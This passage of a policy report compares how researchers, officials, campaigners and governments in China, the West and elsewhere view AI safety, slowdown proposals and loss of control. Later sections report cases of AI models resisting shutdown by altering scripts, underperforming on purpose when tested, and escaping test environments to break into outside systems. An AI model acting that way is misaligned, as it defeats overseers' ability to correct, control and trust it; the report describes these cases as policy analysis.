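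Both surveys are old for a fast-moving field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and its FAQ was written before the results came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that began in the summer of 2025 and includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. The panel's eighth round repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating such questions with enough panelists in each region could show whether experts in different countries react to the same advances in the same way.

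### American local officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in 2023.

| Local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
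| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, about three times what chance would explain in random samples of this size. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues note that they can't rule out other events of that year.

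Most officials backed policies such as stricter data privacy (80%), retraining for workers (76%) and rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). None of these policies requires companies to slow the training of more powerful models.

Only 30% of respondents felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The results are therefore a limited guide to national policy. County commissioners don't license frontier models, and members of Congress, who do have a say, hear from lobbyists, security agencies and party leaders. The results are even less of a guide to the views of members of parliament or civil servants in London, Brussels, Tokyo or New Delhi, who work under different laws and mostly have no leading domestic AI company to protect.

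### Elites compared with their own publics

The size of the gap between elite and public opinion depends on the elite group. Few surveys use the same question for both groups, so the figures below are approximate.

| Subject | Elite | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% of AI researchers, many countries, 2024 | 57% in Britain, 2023 |
| Extinction risk should be a global priority | 40% of Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 70% of American voters, 2023 |
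| The government should regulate AI | 74% of American local officials, 2023 | 70% of American adults, 2023 |
| AI does more good than harm | 80% of Tsinghua and Peking students, 2024 | 83% of Chinese online respondents, 2024 |

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The two groups agree more about the risks, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of harms. Campaigners who tell researchers only about the dangers may therefore be repeating what researchers already believe.

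UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a longer report on the same survey, found that researchers and the public also disagreed over who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. Researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main decisions about the technology rather than before them. A public vote on how fast to develop frontier AI would be a clear example of upstream involvement.

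American local officials, by contrast, resembled their voters. In a Rethink Priorities poll, 70% of adults favored federal regulation, and support in other American polls from around that time ranged from 55% to 82%, so the officials' 74% was not unusual. Officials also grew more negative about AI during the same period as the public. Officials who live among their voters and know little more about AI than those voters do may be reacting to the same news.

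In China, the students were roughly as positive about AI as the people Ipsos polled online that year. Elite and popular opinion may be similar, or the Ipsos respondents may be more like the students than like people in rural China. Neither group includes the officials who make Chinese AI policy.

### Employers, governments and private opinions

People who work for AI companies could understate the danger to avoid regulation, or overstate it because a dangerous product sounds powerful. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5%, which suggests that neither motive had a large effect. But industry researchers' share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents, and those most loyal to their employers may have chosen not to respond.

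Confidential surveys probably reflect private opinion better than interviews and speeches do. AI Impacts argues that its results disproved a common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. But such a survey can't show how much an individual's public statements differ from their beliefs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may not say so in public, because colleagues would think it alarmist or because nobody has asked.

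An experiment could test whether AI specialists hold back their concerns in surveys. Researchers would tell a random half of those invited that their names would appear beside their answers, and promise the other half confidentiality. If the named group gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe, the difference would show roughly how much specialists hold back. Researchers would also have to check whether the two groups were equally willing to reply, since the most worried people might refuse to be named. The results would be harder to interpret in China, because specialists who doubted the promise of confidentiality would answer cautiously in both groups. The study would then find no difference even if they were hiding a great deal.

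## Open letters and campaign groups in different countries

Signing an open letter takes more commitment than answering a confidential survey, because colleagues, employers and governments can see who signed. American organizations launched the three best-known letters on the dangers of advanced AI, in March 2023, May 2023 and October 2025. At least half of the leading signatories of the first two worked in the United States, but Chinese scientists signed all three.

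### What the letters asked for

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by early May 2023 and now gives a total of 31,810.

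The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't call for stopping or slowing AI development, which probably helps explain why Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. None of them is among the leading signatories of the pause letter.

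The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, with no fixed end date. Nobody had built superintelligence at the time, so a company could support the statement without withdrawing a product. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in the first month and later counted 134,015.

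### Where the signatories worked

The signature totals aren't broken down by country, but the leading signatories' affiliations allow a rough count. The table assigns people to the country where their institution is based, though a few cases are judgment calls. Google DeepMind is counted as British.

| Place of work | Pause letter, 111 leading names | Extinction statement, 50 leading names |
|---|---|---|
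| United States | 56 | 31 |
| Britain, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand | 24 | 10 |
| Continental Europe, including Russia | 22 | 3 |
| Mainland China | 1 | 4 |
| Elsewhere or unclear | 8 | 2 |

Neither list of leading names includes anyone working in India, Japan or Latin America. The pause letter's list has one person each from Nigeria and South Africa.

The organizers of the extinction statement chose which names to put first, and a reader who looks only at the top of the list will overestimate Chinese support. Four of the 50 leading names (8%) worked in mainland China, but TechNode (2023) counted only three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories at the launch (less than 1%): Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All three are among the first 16 names. An early copy of the Center for AI Safety's longer list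 also includes Brian Tse, the head of the Beijing organization Concordia AI, two professors in South Korea and the head of a Japanese company.

Zeng was the only person from mainland China among the pause letter's 111 leading names. If people working in China had made up 8% of those names, as they did in the University College London survey of AI researchers, there would have been about nine.

Language and personal contacts probably mattered more than national interest. No Chinese laboratory had matched GPT-4 in March 2023, and the pause would have stopped OpenAI first, so national interest is not an obvious explanation. The Future of Life Institute offered the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese, Japanese or Hindi. The Center for AI Safety verified signatures on the extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement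 Press Release*. This keeps out fake names, but an organizer's contacts also influence who hears about a statement.

Publicity for the 2025 statement named different signatories for different audiences. Hardin's announcement names about 25, including the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, but nobody who works in China. The institute's newsletter names Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, and Peng Zhang, probably the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Some senior figures in Chinese AI are therefore willing to call publicly for a conditional ban, though we can't tell from these few names how many of their colleagues agree.

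### Wording that both sides could sign

Chinese scientists play a much larger part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started in 2023. The first took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The counts below use the names and affiliations listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

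| Meeting | Signatories | From mainland China | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Proof of safety from developers and red lines that others can verify |
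| London, April 2026 | – | – | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement shows how the participants found common ground. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
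- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross these lines

These rules restrict what AI systems may do but don't limit how fast a country may develop them. A signatory could accept all five and still want rapid progress, which may be why Zhipu AI's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could sign. The participants also wanted governments to register the largest training runs, and developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their rules for access to global markets. Strict enforcement could stop some projects, as a ban would, though the proposal doesn't call for a general pause.

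The Venice participants called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that it benefits every country. A Chinese scientist can endorse that without accepting that the United States should write the rules. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the statement's warning that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, which also blames no country.

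The London statement gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the common threat as "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, gaining the ability to launch attacks that once required a government's resources. This wording leaves out the much harder subject of cyberattacks by governments. The signatories also wanted a legal agreement under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and a delayed release. This is probably their closest proposal to a slowdown, but it would delay the release of models rather than their training.

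The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints both, and calls the Chinese text the official translation. In English, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they ask states to commit to working together on prevention. The English text defines non-state actors partly by their intent and capacity to misuse AI, and the Chinese text by their lack of government authorization. In the English version, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while in the Chinese version it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference in numbers looks like a translation error, but the other two differences could matter if governments used the text as a starting point for negotiations.

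The participants also had access to officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they presented the Beijing proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This account comes from the organizers, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, provides somewhat more independent support. It says that unofficial dialogues, including those at Ditchley and Beijing, informed later official negotiations, though that doesn't mean they changed the outcome.

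### Campaigning where protest is free

In democracies, campaigners can pressure companies and legislators directly. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes through national groups. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI asks members of Parliament to support limits on superintelligence. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's London offices on February 28, 2026.

The number of parliamentary supporters would be a limited guide to what Parliament will do. Members can endorse a statement without voting on a law, and the government largely controls which bills get time to pass. Turnout at a London protest would be an even poorer guide to British opinion, because it depends on how many committed supporters live nearby and how well organizers reach them.

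American campaigners work with both parties and with groups that have other reasons to distrust AI. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. This coalition can reach many voters, but a union worried about its members' jobs may want different limits on frontier AI than a group worried about extinction. The 2025 superintelligence statement also has bipartisan support, including from seven former members of Congress, who no longer had to face voters or party leaders.

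More recent appeals ask governments to reach an agreement with one another. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 petition led by online video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". People from almost any country can sign, but the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures only to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Fortune (2026) reported in July on another letter, which called for international coordination in building the tools for a slowdown. Some experts suggested an agreement like those on nuclear arms.

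The French Center for AI Safety helped organize a call in September 2025 for governments to agree on red lines for AI. The call had 200 initial signatories and was announced at the United Nations General Assembly by Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines. The organizers suggested prohibitions, such as a ban on AI that designs biological weapons, but left the choice to governments. A campaign at the United Nations suits countries with no leading AI company, because their national parliaments have little direct power over American or Chinese developers.

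Open letters have too few leading signatories from outside Europe and North America to show how well organized campaigning is in any country there. Local groups in India, Japan, Africa and Latin America may work mostly in languages other than English or concentrate on jobs, surveillance or discrimination. Such groups would not appear among the signatories of English-language letters about superintelligence.

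### Expert advice in China

The Chinese government restricts independent organizations and street protest, so people who want more AI safety usually advise, do research or help write technical standards. At the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, argued that uncertainty about AI called for precaution and that countries urgently needed to agree on red lines. It cited both the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed, and the scientists' dialogue in Beijing. Tse, its chief executive, later signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement.

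Concordia AI also publishes an English-language newsletter about the Chinese debate. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, privately discussed safety with Chinese officials. Few Western campaigners have direct access to their own government's leaders. But ControlAI could organize a march if ministers ignored it, whereas Concordia AI could lose its access if it criticized the Chinese government too openly. Its public statements may therefore be milder than its staff's private views.

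Some advocates are also close to the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. Its leading figures include Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. All three have signed IDAIS statements. The association's leaders credibly claim government support, but their exact relationship with the government is unclear. Their signatures could reflect personal conviction, a position the government is willing to let them test abroad, or both.

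Technical standards can also influence developers. Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at a state research academy and chair groups within an AI industry alliance. Hu's group works on security governance. If such groups agree on how companies should test their models, they can change what companies do without a new law or a public campaign.

Western campaigners who favor international limits follow this work closely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled Chinese statements on AI risk in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). These statements are useful evidence against the claim that nobody in China takes the danger seriously. But a collection of promising signals leaves out the less promising ones, so it can't show how common such concern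 is.

### Missing names and missing protests

A signature is good evidence that someone is willing to endorse a text in public, but we can infer little about people's beliefs from their not signing. Only one of the pause letter's 111 leading signatories was from mainland China, compared with 13 of the 24 signatories of the Beijing red lines statement a year later. The two texts contained different demands, so this comparison can't show how much invitations mattered. Still, it suggests that who organizes a statement, and where, can strongly affect who signs it.

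The risk of signing also depends on the signatory's position and country. A professor as eminent as Yao can endorse a ban more safely than a young engineer at a Chinese AI company, whose employer and government both want rapid progress. An engineer in California might lose a job or a promotion by signing, but is less likely than the Chinese engineer to get into trouble with the state.

Signatures on the pause letter do not match levels of public concern across countries. Brazilians were almost as concerned about AI as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, and the letter was available in Portuguese, but none of its leading signatories worked in Brazil.

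The absence of protest is even harder to interpret where protesting is dangerous. List experiments by Carter and colleagues suggest that far more Chinese people are afraid to protest than admit it when asked directly. An absence of protests outside a Chinese AI company is therefore compatible with almost any level of public concern about what the company is building.

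## How governments define AI safety, from official texts and summits

Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on AI safety, but their governments use the term for different things. A campaigner who asks all these governments to take AI safety more seriously is therefore making several different requests. In Chinese documents, the term covers banned political content and access to foreign chips. In the European Union (EU), AI safety is partly a matter of product law. The United States and Britain dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025.

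### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, it covers human control over AI, the content AI produces, and cybersecurity. Official translators have to pick an English word each time. On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of China's main guidance on the subject, *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the name of the standards committee that issued it. In the English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to put equal emphasis on "development and security". Counts of the word "safety" in translated Chinese documents therefore partly reflect translators' choices, so it is better to look at what harm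 each passage describes.

Chinese officials can use the term *anquan* for problems with banned content and for loss of control over an AI system. A chatbot that describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would break Chinese content rules even if its operator controlled it completely. Loss of control can also happen without any banned content, for example if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, disabled its own off switch.

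### China's documents from 2023 to 2026

President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Most of it concerns relations between countries. China calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes forming exclusive groups to hold others back. On political stability, it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". In a single clause, China asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The text mentions unpredictable risks but not catastrophe.

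In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a broad reform program at its Third Plenum, a meeting that often sets policy for years. In the section on culture and online content, the committee promised to improve how China develops and manages generative AI. In the section on national security, it promised a system for overseeing AI safety, in a passage that also covers food, medicines, biological hazards and cybersecurity. Party leaders seem to have treated content and AI safety as separate tasks. But the program doesn't define AI safety, and since the term appears alongside food and medicines, it could refer to ordinary accidents as well as to AI escaping human control.

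TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has added detail in a new framework every September since 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a European standards project's reprint of the official English text, presents the first version as a way to carry out Xi's initiative. According to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), that version divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. Later versions add a third group for wider effects on society, such as unemployment. Version 3.0 also includes AI escaping human control in this group.

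Version 3.0 gives development and safety equal weight but, in the same sentence, calls innovation the "first priority". It also promises work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. Content control appears throughout the more technical passages. For instance, it warns that false or biased training data can harm a model's "value alignment" and even lead it to produce illegal information. Alignment here includes keeping a model's output within Chinese law as well as following human values.

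Version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Its wording about technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" closely follows a complaint in the 2023 initiative. A threat to supplies is plainly an *anquan* problem, though few Western researchers would call a ban on chip exports an AI safety problem.

Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulations. TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots and similar services set pass marks for content. Testers draw 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 900 of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. A pass mark for loss of control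 would be harder to set, because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute's founding document listed four areas to test: capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The two institutes jointly tested some models before their release.

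In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government now gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its work, and the institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not deal with freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and its research on loss of control did change less than its name and public emphasis. Its research agenda from May 2025 includes autonomous systems, alignment and control, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the limits of one of the institute's test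 environments.

The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center still tests models for what Lutnick's department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also now responsible for assessing rivals' AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

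In September 2025, in one of its early projects, the center evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them less capable and less secure than American models, and more likely to repeat misleading Chinese government narratives. Checking for such narratives is a form of content testing, though a poor score doesn't keep a model off the American market the way it could in China.

Not all other countries followed. India announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025, and Japan kept the name of its existing institute. The Carnegie Endowment identifies China's counterpart as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025.

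### Rights, products and systemic risk in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, having begun work on it before ChatGPT's release. The law's stated aims are to improve the European market and encourage "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

- **Rights:** The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. A system can break these rules while working exactly as its developer intended.
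- **Trustworthy products:** AI used in hiring, education or medical devices, for example, counts as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, much as makers of elevators must show that their products meet safety requirements before selling them.
- **Systemic risk:** This applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose faults could spread through the many products built on them. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

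The EU AI Act treats frontier AI safety mainly as a matter of systemic risk. It mentions control over AI only in an explanatory passage, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explicitly lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

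The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, because EU countries keep those powers. An unsafe autonomous weapon could therefore fall outside the EU's main law on AI safety. The scope of AI safety under the Act depends here on the EU's legal powers more than on any view about the danger.

### Access and a share in making the rules

A country with no frontier developer may see being unable to afford AI as a more certain harm than losing control of it. The Indian government's November 2025 AI guidelines include the principle "innovation over restraint", under which responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal. The guidelines also cover deepfakes, discrimination and national security, but do not propose a general AI law.

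Other governments have linked safety to who makes the rules. In July 2025, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement that put the United Nations at the center of AI governance. The African Union's 2024 strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development. China supports this position and gains from it. In its 2023 initiative, China asked for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the newest framework, quotes an official researcher who stresses helping the Global South build its own AI capacity.

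Governments that hold this view may still accept that advanced AI could be dangerous. But they may ask who would enforce a slowdown and whether it would leave today's AI leaders permanently ahead. A proposal that guaranteed them access to existing models might win more support from India or Kenya than one based only on the risk of extinction.

### Four summits

| Summit | Severe risk in the main texts | Who signed and who did not |
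|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States; no participating country refused |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | "Severe risks" from weapons and from systems that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China took part but did not sign |
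| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Praise for earlier safety work, but no discussion of catastrophe | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Security as a basis for trust and economic benefits | 86 countries and two organizations at first, including the United States, Britain and China |

The Bletchley and Seoul summits had the strongest language on severe risk. At Seoul, ministers described AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves. This is probably the closest to a slowdown of all the commitments made at the four summits, though it came from companies rather than governments.

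The French hosts broadened the subject to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. The Paris statement commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety, but information integrity was the only area where it promised to keep addressing risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's refusal should not be counted as opposition to AI safety, because it objected partly that the statement neglected a serious risk.

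China sent a delegation to the Paris summit and signed the summit's statement. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that China launched its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes at the summit, and that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained AI competition.

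The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration's seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, training, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). Its signatories called secure AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" but made no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, 2026, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

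Reports disagree about how many countries signed the New Delhi declaration. ThePrint (2026) gives 88 countries, but its list of signatories includes the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund, which are not countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organizations, probably because some joined later.

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the language on severe risk became weaker. Vague texts are easier to sign, which helps explain why the United States accepted the one from New Delhi a year after rejecting the one from Paris. But Bletchley was a much smaller meeting by design, and each host chose the subject. The change in wording therefore shows what large groups of governments could agree to put in writing, but it can't show that officials had become less worried. Severe risk was also covered elsewhere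 by then, in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley and that discusses loss of control at length.

### "Loss of control" in three countries

Officials in China, Britain and the United States have all written about AI escaping human control, but their positions have diverged since 2023.

| | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A future possibility: AI gains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | A possible sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Reported cases of models that resist shutdown or break out of tests |
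| Britain | One of the safety institute's four subjects for testing | Absent from the examples given for the new name, but still in the research agenda | A Chinese model gets around a test environment |
| United States | One of the dangers that trigger reporting duties under President Biden's order | Trump revokes the order; the new plan funds research on controlling AI | – |

The Chinese wording has become more concrete. In 2024, according to The Straits Times, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out AI that became self-aware and sought power. In 2025, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer report that the 2025 version also called for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. In 2026, TC260 described some dangers as already present. A box describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse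 on purpose when they recognized a test, or escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to get a better score. The preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, which Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, translates as a "self-accelerating trend".

The Chinese term, *shikong*, has also broadened. The newest framework uses it for the malfunction of a single robot working among others in a warehouse or on a production line, and guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws. More mentions of the term may therefore reflect concern about ordinary malfunctions, and a researcher would have to read each passage to know which meaning is intended.

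The British institute's founding document described a risk that human overseers might no longer be able to constrain a capable, goal-directed system. The Chinese text describes a similar fear, but the British document does not mention self-awareness. Ministers spoke less about this risk in 2025 because they preferred to talk about criminals and hostile states, but the institute's researchers continued to study it.

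In the United States, Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on certain powerful models, including any that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but his July 2025 AI Action Plan returned to the issue, proposing research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. Biden's order treated a model that evades control as a danger to the country, whereas according to the plan, unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The same research could serve both purposes, but only Biden's reason would justify holding back a useful model that usually follows instructions.

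### Shared dangers or older aims

Some analysts think governments are converging on a common idea of AI safety because they face the same technical risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares China's rules with the EU code of practice and American state laws. It finds growing use of frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to certain precautions if a model becomes dangerously capable. The paper argues that these policies would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's emergency response system, and recommends that Chinese regulators require them. This is better evidence that the policies could fit than that China has adopted them.

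The texts also provide evidence of convergence. The Chinese framework, the Seoul ministers' statement and the EU code all describe AI that deceives people and copies itself as a concern. The incidents in the Chinese framework resemble ones at Western companies, probably including the one in July 2026 when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. However, some of the similarity comes from copying. The passage about "unintended issues of control" in the EU's AI Act repeats the Bletchley Declaration word for word. When two governments use the same sentence, they may have reached the same conclusion separately, or an official may have borrowed the wording from a text that everybody had already approved.

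Other analysts argue that each state defines AI safety to suit aims it already had. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) says that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the West's, despite a growing Western belief that the two are converging. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that the Chinese government's definition puts the regime's security first, and points to the use of AI in policing, courts and prisons. A person under constant surveillance might reasonably call such a system unsafe even if officials never lose control of it.

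Researcher Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the 2025 framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025), which is compatible with both readings. Sheehan and Singer note that AI that escapes human control would also escape the party's control, so even a government concerned only with its own power would have a reason to prevent that.

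The timing of changes helps to separate the two explanations. If shared dangers determined the language, warnings should have become stronger everywhere as AI improved. They did in China, but American officials removed most of theirs between 2023 and 2025, and the obvious cause was a new president. The summits' language also followed the hosts' interests. The evidence therefore suggests that governments have converged on a list of dangerous behaviors, while older political aims still largely determine how much priority those behaviors get and what else counts as AI safety. Governments could use the shared list to begin technical cooperation, such as testing whether models resist shutdown. An agreement to slow development would need shared priorities, and none of these texts commits a government to a slowdown.

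### Belief and enforcement

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". The 2023 initiative used almost the same words, so his statement is weak evidence that recent incidents changed his beliefs. A leader who is confident that people will stay in control could also say this. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

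A text for domestic officials is less likely to be only diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer argue that the 2025 framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, because officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. Version 3.0 also came out at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). However, TC260 also published both versions in English.

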